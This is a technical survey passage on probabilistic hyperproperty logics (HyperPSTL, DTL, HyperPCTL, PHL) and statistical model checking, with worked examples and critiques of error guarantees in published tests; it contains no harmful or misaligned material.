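*Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2019) introduced HyperPSTL (hyper probabilistic signal temporal logic) for systems that change continuously, such as engines and thermostats. Its probability operators work like those of HyperPCTL*, but it has no X ("next") operator because these systems have no next step. Its "until" operator also carries a time interval, and its atomic propositions can be conditions on real numbers, such as x < c.

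In their model, all randomness comes from uncertain parameters. Once the input, the parameters and the initial state are fixed, the system follows a single path. One example is a Toyota engine controller that should bring the ratio of air to fuel within 5% of its target. Let Q be true when the ratio is in that range. The next formula limits how much the time to reach Q depends on the parameters:

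P^(π₁,π₂)((¬Q_π₁ ∧ ¬Q_π₂) U ((Q_π₁ ∧ F[0,d] Q_π₂) ∨ (Q_π₂ ∧ F[0,d] Q_π₁))) ≥ 0.95

The formula requires that, in at least 95% of pairs of runs, the slower run reaches Q at most d seconds after the faster one. A formula about single runs would need an expected arrival time as a reference, which is often unknown for a complex system.

Their fairness requirement for two servers, i and j, nests the operators. An outer run π₁ fixes the time at which server i becomes overloaded. For most runs π₁, server j must be about as likely, in a fresh run π₂, to become overloaded more than t seconds before that time as more than t seconds after it.

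The requirement is so strict that two identical servers fail it when t = 0. Suppose their overload times have the same continuous distribution. If server i's time is at the 80th percentile, server j is overloaded earlier with probability 0.8 and later with probability 0.2. The two probabilities differ by at most 0.1 only if server i's time lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles, which happens in 10% of runs, and the requirement should hold for 95%. A larger t makes the requirement more lenient. If both runs are drawn together, each server is equally likely to be overloaded first, so the pair would pass a comparison of joint probabilities.

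### Conditioning on an observed history

A nested operator in HyperPCTL* can restart from the exact state that a run has reached. An observer usually knows less than that, because several states may have the same public labels. Disintegration Temporal Logic (DTL), which Carelli and Finkbeiner designed for Gray's version of noninterference, conditions on the labels instead. Its operator P(φ | [A], B) is the probability of φ given the values of the propositions in A up to now and the values of those in B over the entire run. With h for the secret input, l for the public input and o for the public output, Gray's requirement is

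P(G (P(X o | [h, l, o]) = P(X o | [l, o]))) = 1

The outer P(G …) = 1 applies the equation at every step of almost every run.

HyperPCTL* can do the same for histories of a fixed length k by matching runs. An outer operator draws π₁, and an inner ratio is restricted to runs π₂ that agree with π₁ on the observed labels for k steps. Each k needs its own formula, while the DTL formula covers histories of every length.

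Matching fails completely when the history is infinite, since a fresh run usually matches it with probability 0 and the ratio becomes 0/0. Infinite histories matter when a random environment, such as a noisy radio channel, drives a system. With env for the propositions that describe the environment, the DTL formula

P(P(bad | env) > 0.4) > 0.1

is true if, with probability above 0.1, the environment behaves in a way that makes the system fail with probability above 0.4. Consider a system that fails with probability 0.45 under 11% of the environment's behaviours and never under the others. Its overall failure probability is 0.0495. Another system may fail with probability 0.0495 whatever the environment does. The formula is true for the first system and false for the second, although the overall probability is the same.

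DTL uses disintegration, a construction from probability theory, to define conditioning on an event of probability zero. Disintegration assigns a distribution over the system's behaviour to each complete behaviour of the environment, such that averaging these distributions gives back the original one. These distributions are unique except on a set of environment behaviours with probability zero. Carelli and Finkbeiner prove that the resulting probability is the limit of ordinary conditional probabilities as the observed part of the history grows.

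The full logic is undecidable. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether some finite input makes a given probabilistic automaton accept with probability above 1/2, which is known to be undecidable. In the encoding, the Markov chain generates inputs at random, and the formula conditions on the input so far.

The fragment with a polynomial-time algorithm, which contains Gray's requirement, can only test inner probabilities for exact equality with each other or compare them with 1, so it cannot express a tolerance ε. A second decidable fragment compares inner probabilities only with 0 and 1. It can condition on infinite histories if the environment's future does not depend on what the system does, but the complexity can be a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the nesting of the formula.

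HyperPCTL* has no comparable exact algorithm. Its designers left one to future work and instead checked formulas with sequential tests on sampled runs. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) offers a Bayesian alternative.

| Logic | What it quantifies over | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HyperLTL | All or some runs, without probabilities | Exactly, with automata |
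| HyperPCTL | Starting states, and on MDPs also schedulers | On Markov chains, exactly, by solving equations on the composed chain |
| PHL | Schedulers of an MDP, and runs | For a fragment, with approximate methods that try to prove or refute a formula; undecidable in general |
| HyperPCTL* | Randomly drawn runs, singly or in tuples | From sampled runs, with sequential or Bayesian tests |
| HyperPSTL | Randomly drawn real-valued signals, singly or in tuples | From sampled runs, with confidence bounds |
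| DTL | Random runs, given an observed history | Exactly for two fragments; undecidable in general |

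## Systems with choices: quantifying over schedulers

If an attacker controls the order of the threads in the thread race, the program is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP does not fix how such choices are made, so a specification must state which ways of choosing it covers.

### Markov decision processes and schedulers

In each state of an MDP, one or more actions are available, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A scheduler chooses among the available actions. In its most general form, it is a function that takes the run so far and returns a probability for each available action. Fixing a scheduler turns the MDP into a Markov chain, so every event has a probability.

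A memoryless scheduler depends only on the current state. A deterministic scheduler gives one action probability 1 at each step. Suppose the message sender has two actions in *try*: "send", with the old transition probabilities, and "wait", which stays in *try*. The kind of scheduler determines which probabilities of eventual success are possible.

| Scheduler | Example | Possible values of P(F succ) |
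| --- | --- | --- |
| Memoryless, deterministic | Always send | 0 and 98/99 |
| Memoryless, randomized | Send with probability 1/2 at each step | 0 and 98/99 |
| With memory, deterministic | Send once, then wait forever | 0, 0.98, 0.9898, …, 98/99 |
| With memory, randomized | Toss a coin once, then always send or always wait | Everything from 0 to 98/99 |

A memoryless scheduler that sends with any positive probability will keep trying until the message succeeds or fails, so randomizing does not change its probability of success. Only a scheduler with both memory and randomness can succeed with probability exactly 1/2. Ábrahám and colleagues show the same with an even smaller model.

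In ordinary PCTL, a bound such as P≥0.95 [F succ] on an MDP must hold under every scheduler, so it is enough to check the scheduler that gives the lowest probability. Some memoryless deterministic scheduler always attains this minimum. But a formula that compares probabilities may depend on values between the minimum and maximum.

### Shared and separate schedulers

Ábrahám and colleagues extended HyperPCTL to MDPs by adding quantifiers over schedulers. With τ for a scheduler, σ(τ) is a state whose runs follow τ. The next two formulas differ only in whether the two runs share a scheduler:

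∀τ. ∀σ(τ). ∀σ′(τ). (try_σ ∧ try_σ′) ⇒ P(F succ_σ) = P(F succ_σ′)

∀τ. ∀τ′. ∀σ(τ). ∀σ′(τ′). (try_σ ∧ try_σ′) ⇒ P(F succ_σ) = P(F succ_σ′)

The upper formula is trivially true because it compares the probability of success from *try* with itself. The lower formula requires that probability to be the same whatever the user does, which is false because one user may always send and the other always wait.

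A shared scheduler is useful when a specification should compare different starting states, such as states that differ in a secret, under the same choices. But a scheduler with memory can base its choices on where the run began. Suppose a new state *start* always moves to *try*. Under a memoryless scheduler, *start* and *try* have the same probability of success. A scheduler with memory can send if the run began in *try* and wait if it began in *start*, which makes the probability 98/99 from *try* and 0 from *start*. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example and proves that sharing a scheduler with memory imposes no restriction when two reachability probabilities have different starting states.

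Even a memoryless scheduler can depend on the secret, because the secret is part of the state. For example, a program might never read the secret h, and set l to 0 and to 1 in an order left to the scheduler. A scheduler can set l to 1 last exactly when h = 1, so noninterference does not hold for all schedulers, although the program itself leaks nothing. Ruling out such schedulers requires a model of what the scheduler can observe. Gerlach and colleagues leave partially observable models to future work.

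### PHL

Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, designed PHL (Probabilistic Hyper Logic) at the same time and independently. PHL quantifies over schedulers and then over the runs that each scheduler allows. With l for a public input, one of its formulas is

∀τ. ∀τ′. (∀π:τ. ∀π′:τ′. G (l_π ↔ l_π′)) → P(F done_τ) = P(F done_τ′)

The scheduler here is the environment, which supplies public and secret inputs at every step, so secrets can arrive throughout the run, not only at the start. If two environments supply the same public inputs, the system must terminate with the same probability under both.

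The condition in brackets pairs every run under τ with every run under τ′, so all these runs must have the same sequence of public inputs. An environment whose next public input depends on a random output does not meet the condition, and the formula then places no constraint on the system.

The same restriction applies to Dimitrova and colleagues' warehouse example. Two robots may be heading for the same place, and the formula allows the second robot's plan to change the first robot's chance of getting there by at most ε. The formula compares only joint plans in which the first robot makes the same moves in every run, so it excludes plans in which that robot swerves when its path is blocked.

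HyperPCTL allows products of probabilities and probabilities nested inside other probabilities, while PHL allows only weighted sums and no nesting. But HyperPCTL requires all scheduler quantifiers to come before any state quantifiers, so it cannot express "for every starting state there is a scheduler". Ábrahám and colleagues note that this form would suit users who adapt their inputs to what they observe.

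### Why checking is undecidable

Both groups used probabilistic Büchi automata to prove that checking their logic on MDPs is undecidable. Such an automaton reads an infinite sequence of letters and moves between its states at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. No algorithm can decide, for every automaton, whether some sequence makes it visit accepting states infinitely often with positive probability.

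This becomes a question about an MDP if the scheduler picks the letters and the random transitions simulate the automaton. An ordinary scheduler could choose each letter based on the automaton's current state, which would make the question easy. The formula prevents this by requiring all runs under the scheduler to have the same sequence of letters, so a suitable scheduler exists exactly when a suitable sequence does. Comparing runs in this way makes the problem undecidable.

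Checking becomes decidable if the quantifiers range only over memoryless deterministic schedulers, because a finite MDP has finitely many. An MDP with 20 states and two actions in each has 2^20 such schedulers, about a million. Dimitrova and colleagues note that checking is also decidable for deterministic schedulers with any fixed limit on memory. For HyperPCTL formulas with a single "there exists a scheduler", Ábrahám and colleagues prove that the problem restricted to memoryless deterministic schedulers is NP-complete in the number of states. A proposed scheduler can be checked quickly, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time.

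The claim that *start* and *try* always have the same probability of success is true for all memoryless schedulers but false when schedulers can use memory. A security check that considers only memoryless schedulers can therefore miss an attacker whose choices depend on earlier steps.

### Searching with a solver

Instead of trying the schedulers one by one, Ábrahám and colleagues translate the whole question into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The translation has four parts:

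1. A variable for each state of the MDP records the action chosen there.
2. For each tuple of states and each part of the formula, a variable records a truth value or a probability.
3. Constraints connect these variables. For example, if the scheduler chooses "send" in *try*, the probability of success there is 0.98 + 0.01x, where x is that same probability.
4. "For all states" becomes a long "and", and "there exists a state" a long "or".

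If the formula begins with "for all schedulers", the method encodes its negation, so any solution is a counterexample.

Loops need an extra constraint. If the scheduler chooses "wait", the equation for *try* is x = x, which any number satisfies, so the solver could wrongly report a probability of 1/2. The encoding therefore gives each tuple a distance. A tuple's probability may be positive only if some next tuple is a target or has a smaller distance. Waiting leads only back to *try*, so x must be 0.

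Ábrahám and colleagues' prototype solved only very small models.

| Problem | States | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing leak in RSA encryption, 1-bit key | 24 | 6 seconds |
| The same, 3-bit key | 112 | 43 minutes |
| Timing leak in a password check | 140 | 85 minutes |
| Thread race, h = 0 against h = 15 | 35 | 28 minutes |
| Simulating a die with a fair coin | 20 | 16.6 hours |

Depending on the model, "for all schedulers" can mean all attackers, all secrets or all designs. In the RSA model, the scheduler stands for the bits of the secret key, while the order of the threads is random. The encoding for the 3-bit key had about 176,000 variables. In the last problem, each scheduler is a possible design for the simulation, and the solver found one that gives all six faces of the die the right probability.

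HyperProb, a later tool by the same researchers, also uses an SMT solver. In Gerlach and colleagues' tests, it took 112 seconds on a thread race with 252 states and ran out of memory on one with 2,412 states.

Dimitrova and colleagues handle schedulers with memory by approximating from two sides. To prove a "for all" formula, they let one combined scheduler control all copies of the system. If the formula holds for every combined scheduler, it also holds for separate ones. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because a combined scheduler can make choices that separate schedulers cannot. For example, suppose each copy tosses a fair coin and its scheduler then picks heads or tails. A separate scheduler matches the other copy's coin with probability 1/2, but a combined scheduler can always match it.

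To refute a formula, the method generates schedulers with bounded memory and checks each resulting Markov chain. With ε = 0.25, it found violations of the warehouse requirement in models with 16 to 625 states, in less than three minutes each. Adding a third robot to one of the smaller arenas raised the time to more than nine minutes, most of it spent generating the last of nine schedulers.

### Relational reachability

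Gerlach and colleagues obtained a much faster method by restricting the formulas instead of the schedulers. They consider relational reachability properties, which compare a weighted sum of probabilities of reaching target states with a constant. A property may quantify over several schedulers, but the quantifiers must be all "for all" or all "there exists". These properties cannot compare runs step by step, so they cannot express the construction used in the undecidability proofs.

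One example is "Do all schedulers reach state s with the same probability as state t?" The algorithm answers it as follows:

1. Extend each state with a record of which of the two targets the run has already visited.
2. Give a reward of +1 for the first visit to s and −1 for the first visit to t. The expected total reward is then P(F s) − P(F t).
3. Compute the highest and the lowest expected reward over all schedulers, which is a standard problem that linear programming solves.
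4. Answer "yes" if both values are 0 or, with a tolerance, if both lie between −ε and ε.

Gerlach and colleagues apply this to von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin toss from a biased coin. The method draws two bits, returns the first if they differ, and otherwise tries again. If every bit is 0 with the same probability p, the outcomes 01 and 10 both have probability p(1 − p), so the result is fair. Now suppose the scheduler picks the probability of a 0 separately for each bit, anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61.

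The scheduler best favours 0 by choosing a probability of 0 of 0.61 for the first bit and 0.59 for the second. The outcome 01 then has probability 0.61 × 0.41 = 0.2501, and 10 has probability 0.39 × 0.59 = 0.2301. The method starts again with probability 0.5198, so the highest expected reward v satisfies v = 0.02 + 0.5198v, which gives v ≈ 0.042. The lowest is −0.042 by symmetry. The property is therefore false for exact equality and true for ε = 0.05.

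The same two numbers can be used to decide whether some scheduler reaches s and t with equal probability. Such a scheduler exists whenever 0 lies between the two numbers, because it can toss a suitably biased coin at the start and then follow either the maximizing or the minimizing scheduler for the rest of the run.

This is also why the more powerful schedulers are easier to handle. With memory and randomness, the possible differences fill an interval, so checking its endpoints is enough to tell whether the difference can be 0. Memoryless deterministic schedulers give only isolated values, and deciding whether one of them is exactly 0 is NP-complete.

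The proof uses the problem of finding a path that visits every point of a network exactly once. In the constructed MDP, each move along the network halves the probability of reaching s. The probability of reaching t is fixed, and the two are equal only if the path visits every point. A memoryless deterministic scheduler cannot return to a point without looping forever, so it can make the probabilities equal only by visiting each point exactly once.

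For general schedulers, the problem is PSPACE-hard and can be solved in exponential time. The difficulty comes only from the number of different target sets, because each one doubles the record in step 1. The problem takes polynomial time if that number is fixed, if runs never leave a target, or if each probability has its own scheduler.

The approach covers three of the four case studies that Ábrahám and colleagues used for HyperPCTL on MDPs. Gerlach and colleagues compared their tool with HyperProb and HyperPAYNT under a one-hour time limit. HyperPAYNT searches memoryless deterministic schedulers by ruling out whole groups at a time.

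| Problem | States | Gerlach and colleagues' tool | HyperProb | HyperPAYNT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin from 20 bits per attempt, ε = 0 | 383 | Under 1 s | Over 1 hour | Under 1 s |
| Fair coin from 400 bits per attempt, ε = 0 | 159,603 | 218 s | Out of memory | Over 1 hour |
| RSA timing leak, small key | 423 | Under 1 s | 3,055 s | Under 1 s |
| RSA timing leak, large key | 1,425,379 | 490 s | Out of memory | Over 1 hour |
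| Thread race, h = 20 against h = 5,000 | 60,012 | Under 1 s | Out of memory | 1,076 s |
| Robot and janitor on a 200 × 200 grid | 7,979,603 | 48 s | Not supported | Over 1 hour |

In the last problem, a janitor may block a robot's path, and the task is to check whether the janitor's strategy affects the robot's chance of arriving. HyperProb supports only one scheduler, which would make the property trivially true. The other two tools consider only memoryless deterministic schedulers, so the comparison on the RSA and thread problems is inexact, and the verdicts could in principle differ. Building the model took nearly all of the 490 seconds for the large RSA key.

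*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach et al.) adds events that happen infinitely often and requirements that combine several comparisons. In one example, processes in a ring pass tokens to random neighbours, and tokens merge when they meet. The usual correctness check is that a single token remains in the end. A faulty ring in which one process never passes its token on also passes this check, since that process ends up with the only token. A relational property detects the fault by requiring that, under every scheduler, neighbouring processes have the same probability of holding a token infinitely often.

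Combining comparisons can make checking harder. If the combination includes requirements that two values differ by more than ε, the problem is NP-complete even when all probabilities concern the same target. Each such requirement is a disjunction, because either value may be the larger one.

### Sampling schedulers

When a model is too large for these algorithms, a tester can sample schedulers as well as runs. Dobe and colleagues applied statistical model checking to HyperLTL formulas on models with nondeterministic choices, and implemented the method in the tool PLASMA. A common way to sample schedulers with memory is to represent each by a single random number. At every step, a hash function combines this number with the history and returns an action, so the scheduler always makes the same choice after the same history without storing a table of choices.

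Sampling schedulers is a good way to find violations but a poor way to rule them out. If 1% of the schedulers in the sampled class violate a requirement, 299 samples include at least one of them with probability 95%. If only one of 2^20 schedulers violates it, 1,000 samples include that scheduler with probability of about 0.1%.

Noise can also produce false alarms. Suppose a tester samples 1,000 schedulers, estimates a probability from 100 runs under each, and compares the highest estimate with the lowest. Even if the true probability is 0.5 under every scheduler, these two estimates will typically be near 0.66 and 0.34. The tester should therefore rerun the extreme schedulers and judge them only on the new runs.

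Resolving every choice uniformly at random is simpler, but it tests only one scheduler. For the message sender, that scheduler reaches *succ* with probability 98/99, so testing it doesn't reveal that a user who always waits never reaches *succ*. Logs from a deployed system are similarly limited because they record only the choices people made.

### The scheduler's role in an agent's environment

Dimitrova and colleagues use schedulers to model an environment's inputs and other robots' plans. The same approach applies to a language-model agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser. An unknown belongs to the scheduler if it has no stable probability or if somebody may set it on purpose.

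| Source of variation | Role in the model |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's sampled tokens | Random, with probabilities given by the model |
| The user's later messages | Scheduler |
| Web pages and emails that the agent reads | Scheduler, possibly hostile |
| The order in which parallel tool calls finish | Scheduler, or random if the delays have known probabilities |
| Other agents' actions | Scheduler, or random if those agents are fixed and known |

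Users react to what has been said earlier in the conversation, so a check restricted to schedulers with a fixed sequence of inputs would leave out most real conversations. Users also can't see hidden instructions, but a check that compares two such instructions under all schedulers would include users who know which one is in place, so it could report a difference that no real user can cause.

A tester who samples schedulers can avoid this by letting them depend only on the visible text. Hashing that text would not work well, because long conversations almost never repeat word for word. A hashed scheduler effectively makes a new random choice each time, so all the sampled schedulers behave much like uniform random choice. Schedulers that react to broad features of the conversation, such as whether the agent has asked for confirmation, differ more from one another and are more likely to expose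 a problem.

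## Statistical model checking from tuples of sampled runs

A tester can apply statistical model checking once a scheduler has fixed every choice. For a hyperproperty, the tester counts tuples of runs, such as pairs, instead of single runs.

### The sampling loop

Take the claim that two runs of the message sender end the same way with probability above 0.8:

P^(π₁,π₂)(F succ_π₁ ↔ F succ_π₂) > 0.8

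The basic loop has three steps:

1. Run the system twice, independently.
2. Evaluate the formula inside P(…) on the two runs, and record "true" or "false".
3. Apply a statistical test to all records so far. Stop if it gives a verdict, and otherwise return to step 1.

The records behave like tosses of a coin with unknown bias P if the draws are independent, the system stays the same throughout, and a finite part of each run determines whether the formula is true.

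Each pair needs two new runs to be independent of the others. The 36 runs in 18 such pairs could also form 630 pairs, but pairs that share a run are not independent, so a test designed for coin tosses would overstate the evidence. If the system changes during sampling, the count estimates an average over several systems, which may not be accurate for any of them.

Checking a formula with a time limit of k steps requires only the first k steps of each run. Without a limit, the tester can stop a run that reaches a final state, but may never be able to decide the formula from other runs. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads is possible and 0 otherwise, and no finite series of tails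 can distinguish these cases. Budde and colleagues note that most verification models avoid this problem because each run ends up staying in a single state that a tool can recognize.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which determines after each record whether more are needed. To test the claim "P is above p", it compares two hypotheses, P = p − η and P = p + η. The user chooses η and accepts either verdict if P lies between these values. Comparing these two hypotheses is enough because values of P further from p are easier to tell apart.

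Suppose T of the N records so far are "true". The test uses the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better p + η explains the records than p − η does:

Λ = T · ln((p + η)/(p − η)) + (N − T) · ln((1 − p − η)/(1 − p + η))

Let α be the allowed chance of accepting the claim when P is at most p − η, and β the allowed chance of rejecting it when P is at least p + η. Wald's rule is to

- accept the claim if Λ ≥ ln((1 − β)/α)
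- reject it if Λ ≤ ln(β/(1 − α))
- draw another tuple otherwise.

The acceptance threshold limits the probability of wrongly accepting because any series of records that ends in acceptance is at least (1 − β)/α times as probable under p + η as under p − η. These series have a total probability of at most 1 under p + η, so their total probability under p − η is at most α/(1 − β). If α and β are both 0.01, this bound is about 0.0101, slightly above α.

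For the message sender, let p = 0.8, η = 0.1 and α = β = 0.05. The thresholds are ln 19 ≈ 2.94 and −2.94. Each pair that agrees adds ln(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.25 to Λ, and each pair that disagrees subtracts ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 1.10. Suppose only the fourth pair disagrees.

| Pairs drawn | Pairs that agree | Λ | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | Continue |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | Continue |
| 4 | 3 | −0.34 | Continue |
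| 10 | 9 | 1.16 | Continue |
| 17 | 16 | 2.92 | Continue |
| 18 | 17 | 3.17 | Accept |

Without the disagreement, the test would have accepted after 12 pairs. If the first three pairs had all disagreed, it would have rejected after the third, with Λ = −3.30. A smaller η makes the test slower because each record changes Λ by less.

*Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* gives two versions of the thresholds, and neither matches Wald's. The version in the appendix swaps α and β. With α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, a program that follows it would wrongly accept about 10% of the time instead of 0.1%. The paper's experiments set both α and β to 0.01, so all versions give the same threshold, ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

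### Testing several probabilities at once

A formula such as |P₁ − P₂| ≤ ε has two unknown probabilities. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* treats them as the coordinates of a point in a square. The formula is true if the point lies in a region D, here a band along the diagonal. The method also needs a smaller region D₀ inside D and a larger region D₁ around it, such as the bands |P₁ − P₂| ≤ ε − η and |P₁ − P₂| ≤ ε + η. The gap between their edges is the indifference region. All three regions must be convex. If D is not, the tester can split it into convex parts, test each one and add up the errors.

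The paper requires D₀ and D₁ to have a positive Hausdorff distance, which only guarantees that they differ somewhere. The test needs a gap along the whole boundary, which the bands have, because otherwise points in D₀ could lie arbitrarily close to points outside D₁, and no test could tell them apart.

Each round draws one tuple for each probability, and the observed frequencies also form a point in the square. If this point lies in D₀, the test continues as follows:

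1. Find q, the point outside D₁ that best explains the records.
2. Find r, the point in D₀ that is hardest to distinguish from q. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence against q in one round of records generated by r.
3. Accept the formula if the log-likelihood ratio of r to q exceeds Wald's threshold.

If the observed point lies outside D₁, the test first sets r to the point in D₀ that best fits the records, then takes the q closest to r. If the observed point lies in the gap, sampling continues.

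For example, let ε = 0.2 and η = 0.1, and suppose both observed frequencies are 0.5. Then q is (0.65, 0.35) or (0.35, 0.65), and r is (0.55, 0.45). The log-likelihood ratio grows by ln((0.55 × 0.45)/(0.65 × 0.35)) ≈ 0.084 per round, so it passes ln 99 after about 55 rounds.

The paper's proof that this test keeps both errors within their limits (Theorem 4) is incomplete. Wald's argument needs hypotheses that do not depend on the data. This holds for a single probability, where the hypotheses are always p − η and p + η, but with several probabilities, r and q change with the frequencies, and the proof treats them as fixed. The proof also assumes that a ratio with a higher average exceeds the threshold more often, which is not true in general.

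Choosing q from the data does not increase the risk of a wrong acceptance. If the true point lies outside D₁, the records are at least as likely under q as under the true point, so using q can only make acceptance harder. Choosing r from the data can increase the risk, because r depends on the same records whose likelihood is then computed under it. One fix is to compute each round's r from earlier rounds only. The likelihood ratio of these r's to the true point then has an average of 1 at every round, and the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α. For a band, the original version probably does little harm, because its ratio depends almost entirely on the difference between the two counts.

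### Four case studies from computer security

The paper applies the test to four problems, with α = β = 0.01. The table gives the range of average sample counts across settings.

| Problem | Verdict | Samples, η = 0.01 | Samples, η = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GabFeed login | Leaks through timing | 370–610 | 2,200–6,200 |
| 20 to 100 parallel threads | Leak the secret bit | 650–770 | 6,600–7,600 |
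| 100 or 1,000 dining cryptographers | Formula holds | 280–1,100 | Not tested |
| Random cache replacement | Performance requirement holds | 110–1,200 | 1,000–11,000 |

GabFeed is a chat server whose login time depends on how many bits of the secret key are 1. The formula requires that the chance of the login finishing within a time limit be nearly the same for two secret keys. For each secret key, the experimenters picked public keys at random and measured the running time. The test found the leak for all three time limits and both tolerances, 0.05 and 0.1.

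In the thread problem, a variant of the thread race, a secret bit determines how many loops each thread performs, and so which threads are likely to write last to the public variable. The Markov chain has at least N! states for N threads, or more than 10^18 for 20 threads. The simulator generates runs without building the chain. The number of samples fell slightly as the number of threads increased.

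The dining cryptographers want to know whether one of them paid for dinner or the US National Security Agency (NSA) did, without learning which of them paid. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Everyone then announces whether the two coins they can see show the same side or different sides, and a cryptographer who paid says the opposite of the truth. Each coin affects two announcements, so the number of "different" announcements is even if the NSA paid and odd if a cryptographer did.

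With a tolerance of 0.05, the test needed about 1,000 samples for 100 cryptographers and about 1,100 samples for 1,000 cryptographers, although the chain for N cryptographers has at least 2^N states. The average time rose from 0.9 to 3.3 seconds because each run takes longer to simulate. Doubling the tolerance roughly halved the number of samples.

However, the printed formula does not express anonymity. It compares how often a shared coin shows each side while some cryptographer has paid, but it does not distinguish which cryptographer paid, so a protocol in which the payer also announced their own name would satisfy it. The sample counts still show that the work the test requires barely depends on the number of states.

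The cache example compares the probability of T hits in a row with that of exactly one miss, for a cache with 256 lines and a program with 1,024 blocks. With a tolerance of 0.01 and η = 0.01, raising T from 10 to 20 increased the average number of samples from 120 to 1,200. If each access is a hit with probability h, independently of the others, the two probabilities are h^T and T · h^(T−1) · (1 − h). Their ratio is h/(T(1 − h)), so doubling T halves it. If T hits in a row were much more likely than exactly one miss at T = 10, doubling T brings the two probabilities closer together.

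The experimenters ran each of the 32 settings 100 times and compared the verdicts with answers from exhaustive solutions or much larger simulations. The reported accuracies imply that 3 of the 3,200 verdicts were wrong, far fewer than the 1% limit allows. This suggests the method is reliable on these problems, but it is weak evidence for Theorem 4, whose guarantee also covers points at the edge of the indifference region, where errors are most likely.

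### Clopper–Pearson intervals

Wald's test requires the user to choose η before knowing how close P is to the threshold p. Wang and colleagues' method for HyperPSTL does not need η and assumes only that P is not exactly p. After each batch of tuples, the method calculates how unlikely the observed count would be if P were equal to p. If the observed frequency is above p, it computes the probability of at least T successes in N draws with success probability p. This calculation corresponds to the exact confidence interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. When the probability is at or below the chosen error limit, the method stops and reports that P is on the same side of p as the observed frequency.

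Suppose we test the claim that P is above 0.95. If P = 0.95, the probability of N successes in a row is 0.95^N, which first falls below 0.05 at N = 59 and below 0.01 at N = 90. Wang and colleagues report exactly these average sample counts for the Toyota engine controller, when they test whether the recovery times of two runs differ by at most 0.15 seconds in 95% of pairs. Their results also put the 99th percentile of the difference between 0.15 and 0.20 seconds.

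The figures for 0.15 seconds are hard to reconcile. An average of 59 pairs means that almost none of the 100 tests sampled a failing pair. But if fewer than 99% of pairs pass, over 40% of the tests should sample a failing pair within the first 59, and each of those tests would need at least 93 pairs to accept the claim.

For several probabilities, the method searches for a box around the observed frequencies that fits inside D, and checks each side separately. If side i has error αᵢ, the combined error is 1 − (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αₙ). The paper's formula omits the inner "1 −". A box covers only part of a diagonal band. With ε = 0.2 and both frequencies at 0.5, the largest centred box runs from 0.4 to 0.6 in each direction, and meeting an error limit of 0.01 takes about 200 rounds. The multidimensional Wald test needed about 55 rounds, but it also assumed a gap of η = 0.1.

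Checking after every batch invalidates the error guarantee. The Clopper–Pearson calculation is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but Wang and colleagues' proof applies it at whatever sample size the test stops at. Kueffner and colleagues compare this mistake to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". Random fluctuations will eventually push the observed frequency across any boundary of this kind, even if P = p.

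The error can be large when P is very close to p. Suppose both are 0.5. The test then stops with probability 1 and is equally likely to report "above" or "below". If p stays at 0.5 but P is a tiny amount higher, the records look almost the same, so the test wrongly reports "below" nearly half the time, whatever the error limit. Wang and colleagues' experiments had accuracies of 0.98 or higher, but they did not test values this close to the threshold.

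Budde and colleagues found that stopping as soon as a Clopper–Pearson interval is narrow enough is also unsound. Of the ten tools in their survey that estimate a probability to a chosen precision, only two used a sound method by default. They recommend computing the sample size in advance from the worst case. For 95% confidence and η = 0.01, this takes 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for the Okamoto bound, which those two tools use.

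A tester who wants to keep checking can divide the error limit among the checks, for example by allowing α/2 at the first, α/4 at the second and so on. Confidence sequences are usually more efficient. These are series of intervals that, with the chosen confidence, all contain the true value, however long sampling continues. On MDPs, Kueffner and colleagues' tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method. With any such correction, the test will probably never stop if P = p.

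### A Bayesian test

*Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of P is before sampling. By default, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The test computes the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the records if the formula is true divided by their probability if it is false. Each probability is an average, weighted by the prior, over the values of P for which the formula is true or false, respectively. The test accepts the formula when the factor reaches 1/α and rejects it when the factor falls to β.

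In the experiments, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid and move at random. The formula requires the probability that they collide within K steps to be at most 0.5. If N pairs of runs contain no collision, the Bayes factor is 2^(N+1) − 1, which first exceeds 100 at N = 6. The program doubles the sample size between checks, so with α = 0.01 it stops at 8 pairs.

| Grid | K | Samples, Bayesian test | Samples, Wald-type test with η = 0.01 |
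| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 3 | 20 | 256 |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 12 | 225 |
| 4 × 4 | 8 | 3,818 | 3,604 |
| 10 × 10 | 8 | 8 | No verdict in 30 minutes |

The paper concludes that the Bayesian test is more efficient, but the comparison depends heavily on η. The Wald-type test compares 0.49 with 0.51 even if the true probability is close to 0. A plain Wald test with η = 0.2 would accept after six collision-free pairs. The Bayesian test had no advantage on the 4 × 4 grid with K = 8, where the large sample counts suggest that the probability is close to the threshold.

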